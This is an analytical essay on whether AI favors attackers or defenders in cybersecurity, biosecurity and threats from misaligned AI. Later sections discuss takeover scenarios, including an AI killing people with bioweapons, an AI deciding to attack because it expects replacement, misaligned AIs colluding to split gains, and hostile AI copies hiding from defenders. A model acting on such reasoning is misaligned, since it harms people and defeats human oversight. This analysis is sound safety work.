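Many organizations don't meet these conditions. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the debate has focused too much on companies like Google, which can afford the latest defenses and the staff to use them. They call most other organizations "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor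 authentication (a second check besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Worldwide security spending was on track to reach $213 billion in 2025, but it was very unevenly distributed.

Murphy and Stone think that many of these firms have escaped so far because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose a criminal could collect $20,000 from one small firm in 20, or $1,000 per attempt on average. If an attempt takes $3,000 worth of work, the criminal loses money by attacking. If AI cuts that cost to $300, all 20 firms become worth attacking. The average cost of a successful attack falls from $60,000 to $6,000. For a firm that spends $10,000 on security, the attacker-to-defender cost ratio therefore falls from 6 to 0.6, even though the firm's defenses haven't changed.

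Lohn expects AI to help smaller organizations more than large ones, because it can do work they can't hire people to do. Murphy and Stone reply, in effect, that such firms have neglected even cheap and familiar precautions, and usually spend more only after someone has attacked them. Each side is probably right about some kinds of protection. A phone that updates itself, or a company's email on a large provider's servers, gets safer without any decision by the user. But someone at a hospital or factory has to find the money to change its twenty-year-old custom software, and accept the risk of doing so.

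A September 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests that well-run organizations have a related problem. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument of Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers. He says attackers' work is suitable for automation because they can easily tell whether they have succeeded. Defenders often can't tell, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair or a wrong setting can do as much damage as an intruder. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

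This argument is about institutions more than physics, since Chismon doesn't say that machines are worse at repairing flaws than at using them. He recommends that organizations begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports, and judge further automation partly by how easily they could reverse its actions. The NCSC is developing a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work by the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute, is more hopeful, and describes how AI could greatly improve defense by strengthening systems in advance and detecting threats. The two positions are compatible if organizations can let AI act on its own without losing control of their systems, but Chismon regards that as an unsolved problem.

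### Record repairs without a wave of attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. According to Martin, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates by September 22, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that the number of attacks would increase dramatically in the near future. A year later that increase had not appeared, which counts against the most pessimistic forecasts. One possible reason is that finding flaws was never the main thing holding criminals back. They also need people to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money, and AI may not have made all of that cheaper yet. The steady number of zero-days in use up to 2025 fits this explanation.

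The count of repairs is much weaker evidence that defenders are winning, because it measures how much work software makers have done, and a high count may partly mean that there was more to fix. Three months is also a short time. If organizations still take 55 days to install half of the repairs for flaws that attackers are known to use, many of that summer's repairs were not yet in place by late September. Some attacks, particularly those by spies, also go unnoticed for a long time.

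The lack of a surge also cannot mean that AI models were incapable of breaking in. Martin reports that over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests. Most of them used basic means, including leaked credentials such as passwords, which still work on a fully patched computer.

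## Biological evidence on whether protection can arrive in time

A company that takes 55 days to install a software patch may lose some data. The same delay in an epidemic can decide how many people die, because the pathogen keeps multiplying while defenders prepare. The Course Correct notes that people in biosecurity often call their field "offense-dominant", and some writers who are optimistic about defense in other fields make an exception for biology.

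### Germs copy themselves and vaccines don't

The best-known recent version of this argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Of the ways AI could help individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, biological attacks worry him most. He argues that biological agents spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect them and then quickly organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless the response is extremely fast, which it rarely is, much of the harm happens before it can help. He concludes that we should expect little from defense for now and rely mainly on prevention, though future technology might change the balance. He is more hopeful about computer security.

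Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studies biological weapons, argued in the early 2000s that biological warfare favors the attacker. One of his reasons resembles the one-gap argument. There are many possible agents, and a typical vaccine takes years to develop and protects against only one of them.

Bodies are also harder to repair than computers. A software company can send the same update to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine maker has to produce every dose, someone has to inject it, and the body then needs a week or two to respond.

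A simple formula shows why the delay matters so much. Early in an epidemic, if infections double every T days, the number after t days is

I(t) = I(0) × 2^(t/T)

If infections double every five days, ten infections become 160 after 20 days and about 10 million after 100. A defense that arrives ten days later faces four times as many infections. Infections stop doubling at this rate once people start avoiding each other or becoming immune. Unlike an army, which pays for every shell it fires, an attacker who releases a germ doesn't pay for its later copies, so the cost of the attack barely depends on how much damage it does.

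The attacker's advantage comes from the germ's ability to copy itself, combined with the defender's delay. An agent that doesn't pass from person to person lacks this advantage, because it harms only the people the attacker manages to reach. Entropy has no special role, since a germ is highly ordered and most random changes damage it, as they would damage any machine.

Defenders can self-replicate too. An immune cell that recognizes a germ divides into thousands of copies. The first time the body is exposed to a germ, this takes a week or more, often long enough for the person to become seriously ill. A vaccine works mostly by removing this delay, because it starts the immune response before infection.

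Nor do defenders have to stop every infection. If each infected person infects R others on average, the epidemic shrinks once R falls below 1. When everyone is equally likely to catch and spread the disease, the share of people who need to be immune is

1 - 1/R

With an R of 3, two thirds of the population must be immune to prevent an epidemic, and the other third benefits without being immune. Partial measures can also control an epidemic when combined. Suppose that three measures independently block 40%, 30% and 25% of transmission. None of them alone would stop an epidemic with an R of 3, but together they reduce R to 0.945. By the formula for cascades, each case that arrives from outside then leads to about 18 cases in total, and the outbreak dies out.

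### A cheap victory that took a long time

Smallpox eradication is the best evidence that defense against a contagious disease can be cheap. Smallpox was still killing roughly two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against it. In the WHO's official history, Frank Fenner and colleagues estimated that the campaign cost about $300 million, two thirds of it paid by countries where the disease was still spreading, and that eradication saves the world more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the campaign paid for itself in less than four months. Counting only the deaths prevented in a single year, it cost around $150 per life saved.

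In the campaign's later years, health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This kept R below 1 where there were cases, so the campaign didn't need to vaccinate everyone.

However, smallpox was an unusually favorable case for defenders. It caused a visible rash, it had no animal host, the vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and no opponent was trying to defeat the campaign. Defenders didn't have to invent a vaccine, since one had existed since 1796, yet the last natural case came only in 1977. Smallpox is therefore strong evidence about the cost of defense but poor evidence about its speed.

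### Two days to design, eleven months to approve

COVID-19 vaccines give a better idea of how fast defenders can respond to something new. This table gives the time elapsed since January 11, 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome.

| Step | Days after the genome's publication |
|---|---|
| Moderna settles on its vaccine's design | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose in a trial | 65 |
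| Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| Half of the world's people have had a dose | about 660 |

This broke the record set by the mumps vaccine, which had taken about four years. But design took less than 1% of the time before approval, so a machine that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Most of the rest went on trials, which have to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, and on building up production. Distribution to half of humanity then took about as long as everything before it. It was also very uneven, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had had a dose.

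The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including roughly 4.5 million in 2020, when almost nobody was vaccinated. That fits Amodei's warning. Yet the vaccines were far from too late. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that they prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. COVAX, the program that bought vaccines for poorer countries, delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries. CEPI's *Our impact* credits it with saving 2.7 million lives in the countries that got free doses. (CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, helped to found COVAX, so this is an estimate of its own work.)

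Vaccines could still prevent so much harm partly because people had slowed the virus by staying apart until the vaccines arrived. That cruder defense was very expensive, and an 11-month wait would have been far deadlier if the disease had killed a much larger share of those it infected.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have saved about 8.3 million more lives.

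The 100 Days Mission's target is not yet achievable in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026). The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) reports that research funding has fallen for most diseases and product types, and that most candidate products are stuck at the first phase of human trials. Treatments are the weakest area.

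A 2026 Ebola outbreak tested the mission because it was caused by Bundibugyo, a rare relative of the better-known virus. When it began, there was no approved vaccine, and candidates had been through only limited laboratory and animal tests. The record on detection looks better. CEPI (2026) estimates that the delay between the first case and the first report to the WHO was three months in the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, one month for COVID-19, and less than two weeks in 2026. If infections double every two weeks, an outbreak reported after two weeks has about a fortieth as many infections as one reported after three months. Three outbreaks of different diseases are too few to establish a trend, and the dates of first cases are reconstructions, but detection is the part of the delay that defenders can shorten without waiting for a trial.

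### Protection that doesn't need a diagnosis

Some defenses can be in place before anyone knows what the threat is. Amodei mentions air purification and better protective equipment. Both keep particles out of people's lungs, whatever germ the particles carry.

A standard model of airborne infection gives the chance that someone in a room with an infected person catches the disease as

P = 1 - e^(-k/Q)

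Here Q is the rate at which clean air enters the room, and k depends on the germ, the number of infected people and the time everyone spends there. If the chance of infection is 30% at the present rate, tripling the clean air cuts it to 11%. Filters and ultraviolet lamps have a similar effect to fresh air because they remove or kill airborne germs.

There is strong physical evidence that ultraviolet light can disinfect indoor air. Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35% of the animals that breathed it, compared with 9.5% for air from the ward when ultraviolet lamps were on. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that seems to be much safer for skin and eyes, in a room-sized chamber. It cut live bacteria in the air by 98%, even while the researchers kept adding more.

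Results are much less consistent when people can move around. During a measles epidemic in 1941, 13% of the susceptible children in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps fell ill, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found little benefit, probably because children also caught measles on buses and at home. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found 9% fewer respiratory infections while the lamps were on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

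Mask campaigns can also reduce disease by much less than the protection a well-fitted respirator offers. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator lets in at most a tenth of the particles in the air, and a full-face one at most a fiftieth. But in a trial of more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised proper mask use from 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by only about 9%. Most people in the villages still weren't wearing a mask, and many of those who were had cloth ones.

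These trials tested limited amounts of protection against ordinary diseases. People might wear respirators far more carefully if they would probably die otherwise, though no trial can show that. Clean air also protects people who forget about it. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that defenders must always wait for a vaccine. It doesn't yet show that clean air and masks could hold R below 1 across a whole society, and neither measure works against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

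### Large programs and poor results

Few biological attacks have succeeded, though we might expect many if biology favored attackers as strongly as the theory implies. The largest biological attack in American history made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 and killed none. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a desire to commit mass murder, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and it then turned to nerve gas. An accident at a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people, more than all of these biological attacks combined.

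Japan's biological attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s are the major exception. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, and some run into the hundreds of thousands. A captured Japanese soldier reported that more than 1,700 Japanese troops also died after entering an area their own forces had contaminated.

State bioweapons programs have also achieved little for the money spent on them. The Soviet program ran for decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and concluded that such programs rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Much of the necessary skill can't be written down. Teams develop it by working together for years, and secrecy and bad management easily break those teams up.

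Koblentz and Ouagrham-Gormley can both be right, because an effective weapon may be very hard both to defend against and to get. The attacker-to-defender cost ratio has to include failed attempts, which seem to have made up most of the cost in biology.

This record is a weaker test of Amodei's argument than it looks. He points out that none of the best-known attacks by individuals and groups used a contagious agent, because the attackers weren't able to get one. We can therefore learn from these attacks how hard it is to make weapons, but almost nothing about what happens when a weapon copies itself. We can't learn that from states that kept their weapons in storage either.

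Amodei thinks biological attacks are rare because ability and motive seldom go together. Someone skilled enough to cause a plague has usually had a long education and has a career to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have the motive, and even a small rise in the number of capable people can matter when any one of them might act. He takes seriously the objection that disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work or may not find disease an appealing weapon, but he calls this flimsy protection. His judgment seems fair as a matter of policy, though impatience and lack of interest in disease may explain a good part of why attacks have been rare so far.

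### Whether AI makes novices better in the laboratory

Researchers can partly test whether AI has started to remove the skill barrier by measuring uplift, the improvement that a tool gives someone. They compare a group that has AI and the internet with a group that has only the internet.

AI helps non-experts with biology tasks that don't involve physical lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol.

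The results of physical laboratory work are much less striking. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten novices two attempts at a harmless experiment. Four of the five with AI finished it, and so did three of the five without. Staff helped people who got stuck, and a difference of one person could easily be chance. Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people in 2025 that found no evidence of uplift, according to a list of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

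The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 novices for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI models had their safety filters switched off, so the filters don't explain the result.

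Many experts had expected a large effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), written by a coauthor of the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

But only nine people in the trial succeeded, so it can't rule out much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled novices' chances or cut them by three quarters. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 AI might already be "doubling or tripling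 the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. For laboratory work, the trial is consistent with a doubling but suggests that a tripling is unlikely.

The trial also tested models that are now well out of date, and four new ones came out while it was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that wrong advice had held them back, as well as their lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to the risk from current models.

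Real attackers may also do worse than the participants, who were given a working laboratory and separate tasks rather than a whole project. But an attacker could have more than eight weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Adding safeguards was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the models provide such help.

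### Too little data and too much at stake

Nobody has measured the attacker-to-defender cost ratio in biology. There have been too few attacks to estimate the average cost of a successful one. Defensive spending is also hard to count because hospitals, vaccine factories and ventilation mostly serve other purposes. Computer scientists can have AI agents attack and defend real machines, but no one could run the equivalent experiment with a contagious disease. Natural epidemics show only how well defenders perform without an opponent, and the uplift trials measure only one of the attacker's many obstacles. None of the trials compares how much AI helps a novice attacker with how much it helps a public health agency.

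Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, points out the gap between what AI evaluations measure and an estimate of the danger. Forecasters seem to agree that the danger doesn't rise in proportion to what is measured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is an informed guess, but it makes sense if attackers lack other things besides laboratory skill.

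The good record is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that no biological attack has killed millions of people in the 80 years since 1945, and that the chance of one was the same every year. Even if that chance were 3.7% a year, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing no such attack in 80 years. The true figure could be a thousandth of that, and 80 years without such an attack isn't enough evidence to determine which is right. The record is even less informative if the chance is now changing.

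A 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, far more than all known biological attacks since 1945 have caused. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, and a 0.1% yearly chance of another loss that size averages almost $14 billion a year. These expected losses would justify a good deal of spending on clean air, respirators and faster vaccines even if attacks are very hard to carry out.

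## Which asymmetries apply to threats from advanced AI

AI could contribute to attacks in at least three ways. Small groups could use it to do harm they couldn't manage without it. States could use it against each other. And a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, could act against people on its own.

Whether attackers have the advantage depends on how far five asymmetries apply to each of these threats: some losses are permanent, complex societies are fragile, an attacker may need only one gap, some weapons copy themselves, and defenses take time to arrive. This table gives a rough judgment for each threat.

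| Asymmetry | Small groups misusing AI | States using AI against each other | Misaligned AI acting against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss | Applies to deaths, much less to damaged computers | Applies, but fear of retaliation weakens it | Applies most strongly, because people may never regain control |
| Fragility | Applies, though past disruptions were short | Applies more, because a state can keep attacking during repairs | Applies, but reverses while the AI depends on human industry |
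| One gap | Applies if any victim will do | Reverses if enough weapons survive to retaliate | Applies if one success is decisive, and reverses if one mistake exposes the AI |
| Self-replication | Applies to germs and to AI models that anyone can download | Weakens, because germs can spread back to the attacker | Applies, but the AI needs computers for its copies |
| Delay | Weakens if defenders get the AI first | Applies while one state is ahead | Applies strongly, because the threat may be the most advanced AI there is |

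### Small groups with better tools

AI helps small groups mainly by supplying knowledge and skilled work. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 worth of materials and $80,000 worth of expert work, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The average cost per success is then $1 million. If AI does nine tenths of the expert work for almost nothing, that cost falls to $280,000. If AI also doubles the chance of success, it falls to $140,000. At that success rate, the cost can't fall below $100,000, because the group still has to pay for the materials.

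Computer crime comes closest to having no such floor, since nearly all of the work happens on a computer. Biological attacks still need hands-on work, and trials of now outdated AI models found that the models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

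The one-gap argument applies best to groups that don't care whom they attack, such as criminals who would take money from any hospital. A group that wants to harm one well-protected target gains much less from attempts being easy to make, because each failure may expose it. Small groups also have far fewer computers than the largest defenders, and they usually have to wait longer for access to the best AI.

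### States with something to lose

States can already do enormous damage without AI, and fear of retaliation restrains them. AI would therefore matter most if it let one state destroy another's ability to strike back. Suppose a country relies on ten submarines, any one of which could destroy several cities. An attacker that has a 50% chance of finding each submarine, independently, has only about one chance in 1,000 of finding all ten. If the chance per submarine rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Better detection would therefore make almost no difference until the chance of finding each submarine was already high. The defender could also use AI to make its submarines harder to find.

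Big AI projects are also vulnerable to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because a rival could sabotage the attempt, for instance by disabling data centers. If so, the state seeking dominance has a large, visible target to protect.

A lead in AI can be dangerous because the leader may want to use it before it fades, and the rival may want to act before it grows. But nobody knows how much advantage a short lead gives. If it takes years to turn better AI into weapons and trained forces, a six-month lead may not matter much.

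### Why pessimists doubt that good AI would be enough

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that even very powerful, well-behaved AI would often fail to protect us from AI that has escaped human control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) One reason is that attack may be easier than defense. Another is that people may not trust the well-behaved AI enough to give it the freedom and resources it needs.

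Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global cooperation or more resilient societies would solve the problem. The measures he thinks might work are drastic, and include forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AI that people could no longer correct, and building an enormous defensive system after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them. Much of his argument concerns institutions and trust, so it would be weaker if people could reliably check an AI's goals.

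Cullen O'Keefe replied to Tabarrok's suggestion that the balance stays stable because every attacker also has something to defend. He argued that an AI that no longer needed human labor could ruin the breathable air, food and water people need without harming itself much, while people would have to spend enormous sums to survive.

O'Keefe's argument depends on the AI no longer needing people. AI runs on chips from a few complicated factories and on electricity from grids that human crews maintain. An AI that wrecked society would soon lose both, so for now fragility gives people some protection. They would lose much of that protection if robots could run power stations and chip factories without people, even if weapons and defenses stayed the same.

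Other pessimists point out that a defensive AI under human control has to obey the law. It can't break into a stranger's computer to chase an intruder, or shut down another company's AI that hasn't yet done anything illegal. A hostile AI can steal money and take over computers. But working within the law also gives defenders budgets, staff, public trust and help from the police. Legislatures could give defensive AI more freedom in an emergency, though a powerful AI with wide police powers would itself be dangerous.

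The same writers also argue that losing in a single decisive domain means losing everything, which extends the one-gap argument from individual flaws to whole domains. If an AI could take over through biology alone, even perfect computer security wouldn't stop it.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin has argued that an advantage for attackers in one domain isn't fatal, because strong defenses in other domains can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, for example, but he thinks it's unclear whether physical warfare as a whole now favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. Critics have asked how computer security, however good, could make up for weak protection against disease.

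Buterin developed his view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defenses barely improve. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he thinks a world with such medicine would be much better protected against disease.

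Buterin imagines that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate notice of infection by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. That would be enough to stop the growth of even measles, which by common estimates spreads from each infected person to 12 to 18 others.

The result depends heavily on coverage. If each measure affected only half of all transmission, independently of the others, the three factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the combined factor to about 2.9. That isn't quite enough to stop a disease with an R of 3. Buterin grants that such measures may look unrealistic on a short timeline. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with filters and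 sensors.

He is also optimistic about computer security. An attacker who had sole access to a superhuman flaw-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers could find the flaws before releasing their programs. To resist manipulation, people could use their own AI to check what others tell them. That AI could help even if it were slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

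Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humans. He argues instead that an AI in a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail. If a failed attack is worth nothing to the AI, attacking pays only when its chance of success satisfies

p > V_wait / V_win

Here V_wait is what the AI expects to get by staying peaceful, and V_win is what it would get from a successful attack. If waiting is worth 80% as much as winning, the AI needs more than an 80% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, waiting may be worth only 5% as much, and a 6% chance is enough. Imperfect defenses are therefore much better at deterring an AI that expects to do well by staying peaceful.

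*My response to AI 2027* gives three preconditions for these defenses to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### Whether one domain can be decisive

Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that the three preconditions might prevent a sudden knockout, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. France could keep its power grid safe from hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

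This is a strong reply to Buterin, but it doesn't support the single-domain argument. Consensus-1 already dominates industry and military force by the time it attacks, so the scenario isn't an example of an AI winning through biology alone.

An AI's chance of winning depends heavily on how many domains it must succeed in. Suppose it attacks in five domains, and the defense in each has an independent 5% chance of failing. The AI wins 23% of the time if it needs to succeed in only one domain, and 2% of the time if it needs to succeed in at least two. The next table shows what happens when one of the five defenses is much weaker.

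| Chance that each defense fails | AI wins if it needs one domain | AI wins if it needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in all five domains | 23% | 2% |
| 50% in one domain, 5% in the other four | 59% | 10% |
| 50% in one domain, 1% in the other four | 52% | 2% |

If the AI needs to win in two domains, strengthening the other four makes up for the weak one, as Buterin says, but strengthening the others barely helps if one domain is enough. The single-domain argument is true almost by definition if a decisive domain exists, so the disagreement is about whether one does.

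Which asymmetries apply probably depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to kill as many people as possible, the asymmetry in biology is the most plausible candidate, because germs copy themselves and deaths are permanent. An AI that wants to stay in power also has to keep its computers running afterward, which takes electricity, factories, and either people or robots. Hacking alone seems less likely to be decisive. After past software failures and blackouts, people restored most services within days, although nobody was working against them.

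The table's figures also assume that defenses fail independently. An AI good enough to defeat the best defenses in one domain is probably good at defeating those in others too, and success in one may help with the next. If so, requiring an AI to succeed in two domains would protect people less than the table shows.

Even if no single domain is decisive, people still need AI they can trust that isn't far behind the attacker's. Kokotajlo doubts they would have it. He expects the leading companies to buy, join or crush their competitors, and any remaining rival AI to be misaligned too, because its developer was also racing. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, added in the same discussion that separately developed AIs might all be misaligned and agree to divide what they gain.

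Having several AIs from different companies would help if they failed independently. If each of four had a 50% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all four were misaligned would be only 1 in 16. But companies train their AIs in similar ways. If the four always turned out alike, that chance would be 50%.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why misaligned AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people. An AI that sided with people could expose the others. People can also use courts to make their promises credible, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe each other. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer enough and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson conceded that very capable AIs would eventually learn to make useful deals, but people might not.

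There is almost no direct evidence on these questions. When Balassone and colleagues had AI agents attack and defend identical computers, attackers had no clear advantage, but both sides used the same AI model. Kokotajlo worries that defenders will have a worse one than attackers. Buterin gives good reasons to doubt that a superhuman attacker must win, but says less about how the world would end up with several trustworthy AIs of similar strength.

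The two agree that it is dangerous to rely on building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned. Kokotajlo would prefer international regulation of AGI development, which he thinks has a reasonable chance of working even if offense generally beats defense.

### Copies and speed

AI is software, so both sides can copy it. A company with a good AI security agent can run thousands of copies, and so can a criminal who downloads one, if they can pay for the computing. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. At that price, $10,000 pays for more than 200 attempts. A large software company can spend thousands of times that amount looking for flaws in its own software, but a small hospital can't.

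In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of searching for flaws, extra effort by both sides eventually helps the defender if the supply of flaws is limited. Easily copied AI systems could bring that stage sooner for software that large companies maintain. They help less with physical defenses such as air filters, because someone still has to build and install each one.

Copying could also protect a hostile AI, because defenders would have to find every copy. Each copy needs suitable hardware, however, and a large data center is hard to hide. Hiding copies may become easier with time. According to a 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

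Speeding up both sides favors the one with fewer slow steps, which is often the attacker. Defenders can avoid some delays by deciding in advance, for example by agreeing to install security updates automatically. Attackers also have slow steps if they need to build or move something physical.

Speed is a particular concern if AI starts improving itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind fast-changing AI. If a rule takes a year to write and AI improves as much in that year as it used to in five, the rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

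### How long defenders have

Defenders may have a new AI capability before most attackers do. The length of this head start depends largely on how soon the capability appears in open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

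The research group Epoch AI tracks how far these models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Lee and Barry (2026) reported the gap for cybersecurity on October 16 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

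The estimate of six to seven months appears to count back from October. GLM-5.3 was out by September 17, when CAISI, a US government center, published an assessment of it, so the gap between release dates was at least a month shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares release dates and puts the gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February. Because the methods differ, Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't mean that the gap has started to grow.

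Closed models have improved a great deal since April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every attempt. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027.

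A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before it ends. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives an AI to selected defenders first and releases it to everyone later. The head start works if the defenders deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain something equivalent. If deployment and attackers' access each have a constant chance of arriving at any moment, the probability of success is

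μ / (μ + λ) × (1 - e^(-(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders take to deploy their protection, and 1/λ is the average time attackers take to get an equivalent AI. Commey's baseline for 1/λ is about 1.05 years for well-resourced attackers. With a six-month head start, defenders succeed 74% of the time if they need three months on average to deploy, and 32% of the time if they need a year. Six months may therefore be useful for repairing software but far too short for improving the air in buildings. These estimates are for cyberattacks, and the gap between defenders and attackers could be different in biology.

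Commey also compares how much withholding a model delays different groups. A state may be able to steal the model, imitate it or use a foreign one. Under his baseline assumptions, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of getting an equivalent within a year anyway, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance, so releasing the model would add more to the defenders' abilities than to those attackers'. It would add most to the abilities of opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get one. These rates are assumed, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. Still, his analysis suggests that withholding AI protects people from small groups much better than from states.

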